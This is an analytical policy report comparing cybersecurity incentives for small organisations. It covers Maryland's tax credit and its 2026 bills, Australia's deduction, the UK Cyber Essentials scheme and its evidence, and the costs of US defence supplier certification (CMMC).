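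Hill and colleagues recommended that legislators consider redesigning the credit to favour new spending. An incremental credit does this by paying only for spending above a base, such as the firm's previous spending. The operator in the earlier model would spend $53,000 on security without help. If it owes enough tax to use the full credit, a 50% credit on all its security spending halves the price of protection, and it raises its spending to $79,000. The state pays about $40,000 to get $26,000 of extra spending. A 50% credit on only the spending above $53,000 gives the firm the same discount on extra spending, so it still spends $79,000, but the state pays only $13,000.

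The base is hard to choose. If it is last year's spending, a firm that spends an extra $10,000 this year earns a $5,000 credit but also raises next year's base by $10,000. If its spending grows again next year, the higher base reduces that year's credit by $5,000, so the firm gains little beyond getting the money early. A three-year average spreads out the loss but doesn't remove it. A permanently fixed base avoids the problem, but it goes out of date, and a new firm has no past spending from which to set one.

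A moving base can make security worse. A firm that spends $20,000 every year would earn nothing from an incremental credit. If it instead spent nothing one year and $40,000 the next, it would collect $20,000 for the same total spending, but go a year without protection. A firm that replaces its firewall every five years would collect the credit each time, although it would have replaced the firewall anyway, while a firm that renews its monitoring subscription every year would get nothing.

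Maryland already has an incremental credit for research, and in fiscal 2025 it awarded the full $12 million available to 190 companies. Firms that do research have reason to track what it costs, but a firm with 15 employees is unlikely to separate security from its other computer bills. Reconstructing several years of security spending could use up much of an $11,200 award. A simpler rule would pay only for a firm's first purchase of a given control, such as multi-factor authentication. Some firms would still claim the credit for purchases they would have made anyway, but they would not have to calculate a baseline from past spending.

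The analysts' main advice was to consider ending the credit and exploring other options, such as grants. The Commerce Department was already planning a small in-kind programme with federal money. It would train the staff of 40 small businesses, scan their systems, and install up to $10,000 of the most urgently needed equipment and software at each. Firms could benefit from such a programme without having taxable profit, much cash or knowledge of what to buy. But 40 firms is about as many as the credit reached in a year, so a grant programme would have to be much larger to improve on the credit's uptake.

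### Helping the sellers

The credit is partly industrial policy, meaning public support for a chosen industry, because buyers must use Maryland sellers. In its annual report for fiscal 2022, the Commerce Department described the purpose as building up the state's cybersecurity companies. It judged that help to any Maryland business "counts as a successful outcome", a standard that any use of the credit would meet.

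The two aims also have different measures of success. If the credit persuades a firm to switch from a national supplier to a Maryland one, the local industry gains a sale, but the firm may be no safer. If a firm would have bought the same service from the same Maryland company anyway, the credit advances neither aim.

Supporters argued in 2018 that sales help young companies to attract investors, and some start-ups told the state that they could raise $10 for every dollar of revenue. The evaluators could not tell whether the credit had caused any growth. Customers of one company, Epoch, Inc., received almost half of all the credits, about $1 million. Epoch had risen in an industry ranking, but Hill and colleagues questioned whether the credit had contributed to the rise.

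The restriction narrows buyers' choice. Maryland has over 500 cybersecurity organisations, but only 25 companies were certified as sellers in July 2023, and none was on the state's rural Eastern Shore. Firms in 11 of the state's 24 counties and equivalent areas, including all nine on the Eastern Shore, had received no credits. A buyer also gets no credit if its seller has reached the annual limit, as some had in 2026, so the department tells buyers to check before buying.

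Certification does little to protect buyers from bad products. The department checks a seller's location, size or ownership, licences and business plan, but does not test whether the product stops attacks. The law allowed it to appoint a panel of experts to help judge sellers, but by July 2023 it had not done so. The state learns what buyers bought but not whether it worked, because they have no reporting duties after they claim the credit.

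The restriction might also violate the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which prevents states from obstructing trade with other states, because the credit favours Maryland sellers over those elsewhere. Maryland's attorney general warned in 2018 that a court might strike the credit down, but concluded that the law was "not clearly unconstitutional".

### The 2026 bills

The Commerce Department wanted to expand the credit instead of ending it. At its request, legislators introduced matching bills for the 2026 session, SB 25 in the Senate and HB 290 in the House. As introduced, they would have made the credit refundable, dropped the 50-employee limit and admitted sellers with revenue of up to $10 million. They would also have raised the limit per seller from $200,000 to $1 million and ended the programme after 2030. In its testimony for HB 290, the Maryland Department of Commerce (2026) said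 the state had awarded just over $3 million since 2018, less than the law allowed in a single year.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) put the net cost of SB 25 at about $3.5 million a year, assuming the changes would attract enough claims to use the whole $4 million. The $4 million would have been about seven times the amount awarded in fiscal 2025.

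The extra money might not have gone to small firms. A company that already spends more than $100,000 a year with Maryland sellers would have received the maximum $50,000 credit without buying more, so the credit would not have encouraged extra spending. Eighty such companies could have used up the entire budget, which the state awards on a first-come, first-served basis. The Cybersecurity Association (2026), a trade group that supported the bill, argued that the paperwork would not be worth a very large company's time. That may be true of the largest companies, but a firm with 300 employees could easily find $50,000 worth the trouble. The higher limit per seller would also have let four sellers account for all the credits.

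Hawkins (2026), writing for the Maryland Society of Accounting and Tax Professionals, objected to the refund, warning that refundable credits carry a higher risk of errors and audits. The risk is greater with this credit because eligibility depends on details such as who owns the seller. The bills would also have abolished the unused expert panel.

The Senate passed SB 25 by 41 votes to 0 on February 17, 2026, according to LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026), but the bill died in the House Ways and Means Committee, which had scheduled a hearing for March 24. HB 290 did not advance past its January 29 hearing in the same committee. Maryland Tech Council's *Sine Die Final Session Report* (2026) lists both bills as failed. It is unclear whether the Senate's amendments kept the credit refundable. The legislature's summary of the amended bill does not mention a refund, but the Maryland Department of Commerce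 still described the credit as refundable in its March 24 testimony.

It was the second failure in two years, after a broad economic development bill with similar changes to the credit died in 2025. Lawmakers passed a new version of that bill in 2026 without the cybersecurity provisions. The Maryland Association of Counties' *DECADE Act Advances Economic Development Toolkit* (2026) reports that the 2026 bill extended the research credit, including refunds for small businesses, to 2030, so legislators evidently did not object to refundable credits in general. The old cybersecurity credit remains in force.

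A smaller credit might reach more firms. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025) describes a bill that would have refunded small businesses up to $1,000 for a first security assessment and the work it recommended, and up to $500 for recurring costs such as antivirus software. The $549,900 that Maryland awarded to 49 firms in fiscal 2025 would have covered the full $1,500 for 366 firms. Many of them would have been free riders, since plenty of small firms already buy antivirus software, so the $1,000 for a first assessment looks like the better part of the bill.

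Maryland also taxes the services it subsidises. It introduced a 3% sales tax on data and information technology services in 2025, and attempts to repeal it stalled in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Maryland Tech Tax Survives Repeal Efforts at Bill Deadline*, 2026). The head of a small technology firm called the tax a financial hurdle to buying security (Cohn, *Written Testimony in Support of SB 25*, 2026). The credit excludes taxes, so buyers cannot use it to recover any of the sales tax. Once Maryland customers spend about $18 million a year on taxed security services, the state collects more from them in sales tax than it gave back through the credit in fiscal 2025.

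### Why towns, public utilities and charities get nothing

Towns, publicly owned utilities and most charities owe no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit doesn't help them. SB 25 promised to help nonprofits, but even a refund would not have reached many of them, because the bill as introduced limited the credit to those required to file a Maryland income tax return (Maryland General Assembly, *Income Tax*, 2026). Towns don't file one, and a charity generally has to only if it earns taxable income from business outside its mission.

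Legislators can avoid this by naming the eligible bodies and letting them claim the credit without filing a tax return. Congress did something similar in 2022, when it let towns, public utilities and charities collect certain clean-energy credits as cash payments. A town would still have to pay the whole price first and wait for half of it back. That amounts to a reimbursement grant with a 50% match, which is worse than the 40% match that many small communities already found too high.

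### Australia's backdated deduction

Australia offered a bonus deduction, which is worth much less than a credit of the same percentage. Firms with annual turnover under A$50 million could deduct 120% of what they spent on digital technology, including cybersecurity, instead of the usual 100%. The scheme covered up to A$100,000 of spending (Ford, 2023, *Small business tax breaks pass Parliament*). A company that paid the 25% small-company tax rate and spent A$40,000 got an extra deduction of A$8,000, which saved it A$2,000 in tax, a 5% discount compared with Maryland's 50%.

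The Australian government announced the deduction in March 2022 and lost an election two months later. The next government got the law through Parliament on June 21, 2023, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government delivers over $1.5 billion in new tax incentives* (2023). The law covered purchases from March 29, 2022 to June 30, 2023, so nine days of the 15-month period remained when it passed.

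The government valued this deduction and a similar one for staff training at a combined total of more than A$1.5 billion. Adams reported in *Small business deductions worth $1.55 billion appear in the 2023 tax return* that the tax return already included both before Parliament had approved either. The total was a forecast, so it doesn't show how many firms claimed, and it combines security with training courses and every other kind of digital purchase. If the total is lost tax, a 5% discount implies about A$30 billion of eligible spending, far more than so small a discount could have caused.

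A tax credit can influence purchases made before it became law only if firms had heard of the plan and thought it might pass. In the model, an operator that is certain of a 5% discount raises its spending by about $1,600. An operator that thinks the law has an even chance of passing adds about $800, and one that has never heard of the plan adds nothing. The discount costs the government about $2,700 in all three cases.

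Backdating keeps firms that expect a discount from postponing their purchases, but the government should then pass the law quickly, while most of the purchases are still to be made. Maryland's SB 25 had a milder version of the same flaw. It would have taken effect in July 2026 but covered purchases from January, so newly eligible larger firms could have collected up to $50,000 for security they had already bought.

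## Cyber Essentials: a UK certificate tied to government contracts

Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers on some of its contracts to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, much as the US Defense Department sets security conditions for its suppliers. A British firm that neglects its security can therefore lose the chance to bid for public work, which is a stronger incentive than a tax credit that arrives a year later. The rule costs the government little and puts the same pressure on firms that owe no tax.

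### Five controls and two levels

The scheme grew out of attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, writes for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, that investigators judged the attackers capable but their techniques ordinary. One or more of five basic controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Those five became the scheme's requirements:

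1. Firewalls block internet traffic that the organisation has no need to receive.
2. Secure configuration means setting up computers to run only the services they need.
3. User access control gives each person an account that reaches only what the job requires.
4. Malware protection stops harmful or untrusted programs from running.
5. Security update management means installing fixes for known flaws, normally within 14 days.

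At the basic level, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year, and organisations pay a fee for each year's assessment. A company called IASME has run the scheme for the NCSC since 2020, through more than 340 licensed assessment firms.

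The contract rule covers central government work that involves personal information or certain computer products and services.

### Who holds a certificate

The government publishes quarterly counts of certificates. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from a security company that sells help with certification, divides those counts by the number of private firms with employees.

| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Of which Plus | Share of firms, year to June 2024 | Share of firms, year to June 2026 |
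|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 2,150 | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 3,679 | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 4,801 | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

These shares are too high, especially for large employers. A large organisation may hold several certificates for different parts of its business. Charities, universities and public bodies also earn certificates, but the count of firms excludes them. They made up about 15% of certified organisations in the government's 2024 evaluation. If they made up the same share of large certificate holders, about 44% of large firms would be certified, and fewer after allowing for multiple certificates.

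About 2.4% of British firms with fewer than 50 employees obtained a certificate in the year to June 2026. That is low, but far higher than uptake of Maryland's tax credit, which under 0.1% of similar firms in the state used in its first five years. Between 85% and 90% of certificates are renewed each year, which suggests that most organisations stay in the scheme, although the data doesn't follow them individually.

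### Why the contract rule misses most small operators

Whether the rule persuades a firm to certify depends on how much the firm expects to earn from government contracts. Suppose a firm with 20 employees would have to spend £4,741 to get certified, the average for a small firm in the 2024 evaluation. It has a one-in-four chance of winning a government contract that would earn it £15,000 in profit. The expected gain is £3,750, which doesn't justify the cost unless the firm also values the better security. If it can bid for two such contracts in the year, the expected gain rises to £7,500, which more than covers the cost.

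A family-run shop or village charity that never bids for government work has no such reason to certify, however much sensitive data it holds. The rule can also discourage the smallest bidders, because they must pay for the certificate before they know whether they have won a contract.

Organisations give their reason for seeking certification when they apply, and few now cite a government contract, according to CyberSmart's tally. In the year to June 2026, 5,291 certificates (11%) were for a government contract and 5,736 were for a commercial one. Two years earlier, commercial contracts were the slightly smaller category. Together with certificates required by regulators, insurers and grant providers, these made up 29% of the total. The most common reason, at 40%, was to give customers confidence. CyberSmart counts this as voluntary but notes that these firms may be responding to their customers'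 expectations.

### What the 2024 evaluation found

The government commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). In late 2023 the consultants surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and interviewed 33 of them. They also surveyed 516 organisations that had never been certified, nearly all by telephone.

The comparison between currently certified and uncertified organisations is weak. IASME and the assessing firms passed the survey link to their own customers, so nobody knows how many organisations received it or which ones ignored it. Only 6% of the uncertified organisations that the consultants phoned took part. A third of the currently certified respondents were in information and communications, compared with 6% of the uncertified ones. IT or security specialists answered for 43% of the certified organisations and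 8% of the uncertified ones, where administrative staff gave most of the answers. The consultants had no time to match similar organisations and warned that this could bias the results.

Contracts were the most common reason for first getting certified. About 35% of users chose "a contractual requirement" as their single main reason, and 17% said a customer had required it. The survey question did not distinguish government contracts from private ones, although the evaluation's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts. The application data suggests that a good part of these contractual requirements came from private customers.

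Cyber Essentials users said they would have done most of the work without being certified. They rated how fully they would have put each control in place on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages were 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for each of the other three. If 8.4 means that an organisation would have done 84% of the work, the certificate caused about a sixth of the work on those three controls. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in Cumbria, also said it already met around 90% of the requirements.

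The consultants suspected that users overstated what they would have done without certification, and the interviews support this. About half of the users interviewed said that certification had exposed weaknesses. One small firm had never thought about open ports, which are network entry points that outsiders can reach. A large business learned that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody had been monitoring. Most of the currently certified respondents had also held the certificate for at least three years, so they were guessing what they would have done years earlier.

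Three-quarters of users had taken security measures beyond the five controls, most often by adopting ISO 27001, a broader international security standard. The share was 63% among firms with fewer than ten employees. Some users might have adopted ISO 27001 even without Cyber Essentials, and the survey results do not show which users these were.

Officials often quote the finding that 85% of users gained a better understanding of cyber risks, but that figure includes 20% who said the scheme had helped only to a limited extent. Certified organisations were no more likely than uncertified ones to feel very confident that they could withstand a common attack (56% against 59%). The consultants attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified. They could be right, but the result is also consistent with the scheme having no effect.

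Certification costs much more than the fee once the work needed to meet the requirements is included. Users with fewer than ten employees spent an average of £1,894 in total, those with 10 to 49 spent £4,741, those with 50 to 249 spent £6,267, and those with 250 or more spent £31,459. That is about £380 per person for a firm of five and £31 per person for a firm of 1,000, so the scheme costs least per person for the organisations most likely to have security staff already.

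The most common complaint in the interviews was the cost of the changes. Several users said renewal gets harder every year, partly because the requirements change. Some called the basic level a box-ticking exercise for winning contracts and thought self-assessment without outside checks devalued it. Others complained that customers still sent them security questionnaires that were just as long as before. Buyers reported spending over four hours checking each uncertified supplier, and a basic certificate saved them less than an hour of that.

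One owner of a very small business thought the government should go further, saying that "asking nicely is not working". Only 26% of organisations that had never been certified had heard of Cyber Essentials.

The evaluation does not count attacks, and relies on earlier research by Such and colleagues for evidence that the controls work. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015) analysed 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and judged that the five controls would deal with 99% of them. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019) examined 137 flaws that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms, and found that the controls would fully deal with 69% and partly deal with 29%. The evaluation's conclusions mistakenly attribute the 99% figure to the 2019 study. Both studies assume that firms apply the controls properly, which a questionnaire cannot guarantee.

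### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Clark, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government could now prove the scheme worked, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim.

Anne W traces the figure to the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. Horne (2024), the NCSC's chief executive, attributed it to "research from insurers", which makes the evidence sound broader than one provider's records. Neither Clark nor Anne W gives the number of claims or mentions any adjustment for an organisation's size or industry. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says that a UK organisation with turnover under £20 million gets £25,000 of cover, underwritten by AIG, if it certifies the whole organisation.

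The 92% figure is probably an update of an earlier, more informative comparison. Pye Tait Consulting, citing the NCSC's 2023 annual review, reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. Comparing holders of the same policy is sensible because it excludes the many firms with no insurance, but the two groups could still differ in ways unrelated to the controls.

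The certified and uncertified organisations probably got their cyber insurance in different ways. The free cover comes only with a certificate, so the uncertified organisations presumably paid for theirs. A firm that pays for cyber insurance may do so because it expects trouble or has already had some. It also knows that it has a policy, while a firm that got one free with a certificate may forget about it.

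Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Some certified organisations told the consultants that they already had larger policies elsewhere, so they might claim on those after an attack, leaving the free insurer with no record of it. Certified organisations may also have been more careful before they joined, which is a selection effect.

The example below shows how these differences could combine if certification halved the number of serious attacks, which would be an excellent result.

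| Per 1,000 organisations in a year | Uncertified | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks expected without a certificate | 100 | 40 |
| Serious attacks after certification | – | 20 |
| Share of victims that claim on this policy | 50% | 20% |
| Claims | 50 | 4 |

The certified group makes 92% fewer claims, although the certificate prevented only half of its attacks. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds generally:

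claims ratio = effect of the certificate × prior difference in risk × difference in claiming

A 92% reduction means a ratio of 0.08, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4. If the two groups had faced the same risk beforehand and, apart from the certificate, differed only in how often they claimed, the certificate would have prevented 80% of attacks.

Some differences could make the certificate look less effective than it is. In earlier research by the polling firm Britain Thinks, 50% of certified organisations said that attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. Certified firms may attract more attacks or notice more of them, and either would lead to more claims. Some uncertified policyholders also have the controls. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they followed all five controls, far more than held a certificate. So the controls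 probably reduce attacks, but 92% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

IASME and the insurer could learn more by using records they already hold to compare claims by organisations' stated reasons for certifying. Those certifying for a contract are less likely to be unusually careful than those that simply want better security. If both groups made equally few claims, prior carefulness would be a less convincing explanation for the gap. The insurer would still have to allow for claims on other policies.

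### Conditions passed down private supply chains

Private companies can impose the same condition on their own suppliers. They have good reason to, because an attack on a supplier can expose their data or interrupt their work. The condition makes suppliers take this risk to their customers into account.

The best-known example is St. James's Place, a British wealth manager whose clients deal with more than 2,800 independent partner firms that carry its brand, ranging in size from one or two people to more than 300. Matthew Smith, its head of cyber security, said in an interview published by IASME that the company had asked all of them to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and that more than 1,600 had passed in six months. Security incidents among the partners then fell by around 80%. According to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*, the company introduced the requirement in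 2023.

This is better evidence than the insurance figure in one respect, because the requirement applied to every partner and not only to careful firms that chose to join. The company also has a reason to count incidents at its partners, since they affect it directly.

But there is no comparison group. The company also ran regional events, webinars and training sessions for the partners, which might have reduced incidents without the certificate. Smith did not say how many incidents there were or what counted as one. Chance could more easily explain a fall from five incidents to one than a fall from 50 to 10. The 80% figure had already appeared in an IASME summary in September 2024, so it covers less than two years under the new rule. A bad year just before the rule would have made the improvement look larger.

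Changes in reporting could have raised or lowered the figure. Training makes people more likely to notice and report incidents, which would hide some of the improvement. But a partner whose right to use the brand depends on its security might not report a small break-in. Because the rollout was staggered, St. James's Place could check by comparing incidents at partners that certified early with those at partners still waiting. The early ones may have been better prepared, but the company could allow for that by comparing each group's incidents before 2023.

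Partners that depend on the brand had little choice but to pay, and few companies have that much power over their suppliers. If every partner had spent only £1,894, the average for the smallest firms, the total would be about £5.3 million, and Plus costs more than the basic certificate. By contrast, industry representatives told Pye Tait Consulting that small firms may doubt that their much larger suppliers would take a request to get certified seriously.

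In late 2023, 15% of certificate users required their suppliers to be certified too, and another 33% were considering it. Of those asked, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the certificate to manage supplier risk, while 57% found it too hard to say. Clark's claim that companies requiring supplier certification suffer fewer incidents through third parties therefore seems to rest mainly on the case of St. James's Place.

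The government is encouraging companies to require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. In October 2024 it issued a joint statement with six large banks and building societies, which agreed to explore using the certificate more when checking suppliers. CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026) reports that the government launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge on April 22, 2026. Companies that sign it promise to make security a board responsibility, join a free NCSC warning service and require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. CyberSmart, a founding signatory, later described the last promise as applying where the risk warrants it, which leaves signatories plenty of room to exempt suppliers.

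If the pledge works, certification should rise fastest among small firms. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the certified share rose by about two percentage points among firms with 10 to 49 employees and by less than half a point among those with fewer than ten. Most of that growth came before the pledge, so later figures will be a fairer test.

### Free help for charities and legal-aid firms

The Funded Cyber Essentials Programme is an in-kind subsidy for organisations that contract conditions often do not cover. It gives small charities and legal-aid firms, which often hold very sensitive information, about 20 hours of an expert's time but no equipment. Its administrators approved 369 applications in the first round.

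IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) reports that the programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations reach Cyber Essentials Plus that year at no cost. If all of them came from the first round, 84% of approved applicants finished. The number of organisations that reach Plus is a better measure of success than hours of advice, because an assessor has tested their controls.

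Expert time suits organisations that have adequate computers but don't know how to set them up. It cannot help a charity whose laptops are too old to receive security updates, since the charity must replace them before it can pass. Maryland's planned programme for small businesses included equipment as well. A British programme could similarly keep a small fund for the few purchases an applicant needs to pass.

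This programme may have fewer free riders than most subsidy programmes, because a small legal-aid firm is unlikely to buy 20 hours of security advice for itself. But organisations that apply have at least thought about security, and some might have earned the basic certificate without help. The certificate expires after a year. An organisation that cannot pay for renewal may keep its improved settings for a while, but no one will check that it still installs updates.

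The programme is very small relative to the need. The 311 organisations equal about 2% of the certificates that the smallest firms obtain in a year. DSIT (2026), the government department responsible for the scheme, has announced £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience, which CyberSmart says will go mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. Even if all of it paid for certification at the average of £1,894, it would cover about 47,500 of the smallest firms for one year, roughly 4% of such firms with employees.

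### How the controls stand up to AI-enabled attacks

The five controls date from 2014, and AI has weakened some more than others. Firewalls and secure configuration reduce the number of systems an attacker can reach, and a service that is switched off cannot be attacked, however quickly the attacker works. Access control limits what an intruder can do with one stolen account. These three controls cost little to maintain and should keep much of their value.

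The 14-day rule for installing security updates is the weak point. Attackers were using the WordPress flaw within two hours of its patch, and some were trying PHP2Shell before its patch came out. A firm that installed either fix on the fourteenth day would have met the rule and been exposed for two weeks. The rule still helps with older flaws, which attackers can keep using for years against organisations that never update. It also pushes firms to stop using software that no longer receives fixes, which is a serious problem among the PHP servers that Modat scanned.

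Data Connect's *Cyber Essentials* dates the latest version of the requirements to April 27, 2026. Pyralink, a consultancy, says that organisations must still install critical patches within 14 days, but that assessors now expect them to be able to move faster when attackers are already using a flaw. They must also have a written patching policy that covers servers, laptops, phones and network equipment, and the rules on multi-factor authentication are stricter. The 14-day limit was already in place in 2023, when users described it to Pye Tait Consulting. The useful change is the expectation of emergency patching, although an organisation that can patch quickly may still fail to do so.

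Stricter rules may also put some organisations off. The renewal rate fell from 90% in the first quarter of 2026 to 85% in the second, when the new version took effect. Some organisations may have renewed early to avoid the new rules. But the rate also fell between the same two quarters of 2025, from 88% to 86%, so part of the drop is probably seasonal.

The NCSC expects AI to make weaknesses easier, faster and cheaper to exploit. According to CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026), the NCSC advises exposing fewer systems, patching rapidly, monitoring for malicious activity and responding quickly. Cyber Essentials covers the first two but has no controls for monitoring, response or backups. A certified firm could therefore lose its files to ransomware and have no copy to restore.

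Adding those controls would make the certificate more useful against AI-enabled attacks, but it would also raise the price for the firms that already pay the most per employee. Monitoring in particular is a continuing service that a firm of five people can rarely provide for itself. It would be cheaper to scan certified organisations' internet-facing systems throughout the year and warn them when a fix is missing, which would help because assessors currently check a firm only once a year and attackers can look every day.

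## Security certification for US defence suppliers

The US Defense Department also makes security a condition of its contracts, but it asks for much more than the five controls in the British certificate. Tens of thousands of its suppliers must meet 110 requirements. From November 2026, most were due to need certification from an outside assessor to win new work, but in July the department suspended that rule because of the cost to small firms.

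The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme applies to some 200,000 companies, about three-quarters of them small. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, which depend on the most sensitive information a supplier handles for a contract.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not public | 15 | The supplier, every year |
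| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy restricts | 110 | An outside assessor every three years, or the supplier itself if the information is not defence-related |
| 3 | Controlled information critical to a programme | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

The Pentagon expected 93% of the firms that handle controlled information to need an outside assessment, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* gives the number needing one as about 76,600. Most other suppliers would need only CMMC Level 1.

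Level 2 has spread further than the Pentagon intended. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that large contractors increasingly demand it from subcontractors whose work doesn't involve controlled information. They do so as a precaution, since they may need to share such information later, and the subcontractors pay for the certification.

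### Why the Pentagon stopped taking suppliers' word

The 110 requirements have applied to firms with controlled information since 2017. For eight years the Pentagon mostly relied on suppliers to report whether they met them.

The US Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that suppliers did not consistently meet the department's cybersecurity requirements. In 2022 the same office reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. The sample is small, and a firm counts as a violator whether it misses a few of the 110 requirements or all of them. But if a quarter of such contractors had fully complied, ten chosen at random would all be in violation only about 6% of the time.

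Contractors can misreport their compliance without being dishonest. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements and admitted that its own self-assessments had lacked rigour. Technology staff hesitate to report gaps that their bosses may blame on them. The Cyber AB depends on outside assessment for its existence, so its general case for the practice deserves some caution, but any organisation that grades itself would face this problem. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two industry surveys that found contractors growing more confident of their compliance without being able to prove it.

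The government can sue a supplier that lies about its cybersecurity, and the supplier is liable even if no breach occurred. MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million to settle such a case and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*.

Outside assessors also need checking. A 2025 inspector general audit found weaknesses in the Pentagon's process for authorising them, according to Shaw's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*.

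### A timetable that stopped after one phase

| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| II | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

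The Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II on July 13, 2026, and told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). It gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. By late October the task force had set out options including clearer labelling of controlled information, credit for other security certificates and a narrower restart of Phase II. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, dated October 30, notes that these were only options and that the Pentagon had set no new deadline. Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and accept occasional government spot checks.

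One reason for the suspension was a shortage of assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 there were over 110 organisations and 1,100 assessors. About 2,000 suppliers had passed by then, or 2.6% of those expected to need certification.

Most assessors had time to spare, so the shortage does not explain that low number. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI, a company that sells compliance help, estimates that assessors could have handled 1,496 assessments in one month and used 8% of that capacity. Many suppliers were not ready, and others had little reason to pay before the deadline. A rush would have used up the spare capacity. Even at full capacity, 76,600 assessments would take more than four years, by which time the first three-year certificates would have expired. The Cyber AB expected there to be enough capacity by the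 end of 2028.

Pentagon officials told GAO that they could waive the requirement if too few assessors were available. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of checking. The Cyber AB proposed cutting the minimum team from three assessors to two, which would allow up to 50% more assessments. It also wanted to replace the months-long government background checks on assessors with commercial ones.

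The Pentagon's buyers had barely prepared. Programme staff decide which level a contract needs, so their mistakes can make a supplier pay for an assessment it does not need. CMMC officials wanted 70% of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the start, but only 267 had finished it by September 2025.

### What it costs a small firm

The Pentagon estimated that a small firm's first outside assessment costs about $102,000. About $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and most of the rest covers the firm's own time preparing and taking part. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that total costs can reach $593,800 with an outside assessment, almost six times the Pentagon's figure, and $388,600 with a self-assessment.

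Most of the gap between the Pentagon's and the SBA's estimates comes from the cost of the 110 controls. The SBA counted those costs, but the Pentagon left them out because, in the words of its rule as quoted by Delve, they "should already have been incurred". The SBA's figures are also closer to a maximum than an average. If the 120,000 small firms that the SBA says Phase II affected each paid even its lower figure, the total would be about $47 billion, whereas SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion for all small businesses.

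The figure of 120,000 overstates the number of firms facing outside assessment, because the Pentagon expected only 76,600 suppliers, large and small, to need one.

A certificate lasts three years, so the table divides each estimate by three and compares it with a firm's yearly defence sales.

| Yearly defence sales | Pentagon estimate, assessment only ($34,000 a year) | SBA, self-assessment ($130,000 a year) | SBA, outside assessment ($198,000 a year) |
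|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 14% | 52% | 79% |
| $1 million | 3.4% | 13% | 20% |
| $5 million | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

A firm that earns a 10% profit on $250,000 of defence work makes $25,000 a year, so even at the Pentagon's figure, certification would turn that profit into a loss. For a firm with $5 million of defence work, the same cost would take about 7% of the profit. As with the British certificate, the burden is heaviest for the smallest firms, but the US cost can be large enough to make defence work not worth taking.

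By the SBA's figures, the suspension saves a firm that has yet to install the controls only about a third of its costs. The firm must still install them and assess itself, which accounts for about $389,000 of the $594,000 total.

### How the cost reaches the buyer

A supplier can charge security costs directly to a contract, spread them across all its work as overhead, or build them into its next fixed-price bid. Each method shifts some of the bill to the Pentagon. Bostjanick, a Pentagon official, warned in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) that programme costs would rise because suppliers are "going to pass it on to the government."

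Suppliers rarely recover the full cost of certification by charging it to overhead. Suppose a machine shop does half its work under defence contracts that reimburse its costs and half for commercial customers. If certification adds $34,000 a year to its overhead, the Pentagon repays about $17,000. The shop must recover the rest from commercial customers, who can go to a competitor without that expense.

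If all 76,600 firms paid $102,000 every three years and passed on the full amount, the Pentagon would pay about $2.6 billion a year through higher prices. Congress authorised less than that for all four years of the state and local grants. The extra spending would not appear in the budget as a security subsidy, and no one has published a measurement of how much prices have actually risen.
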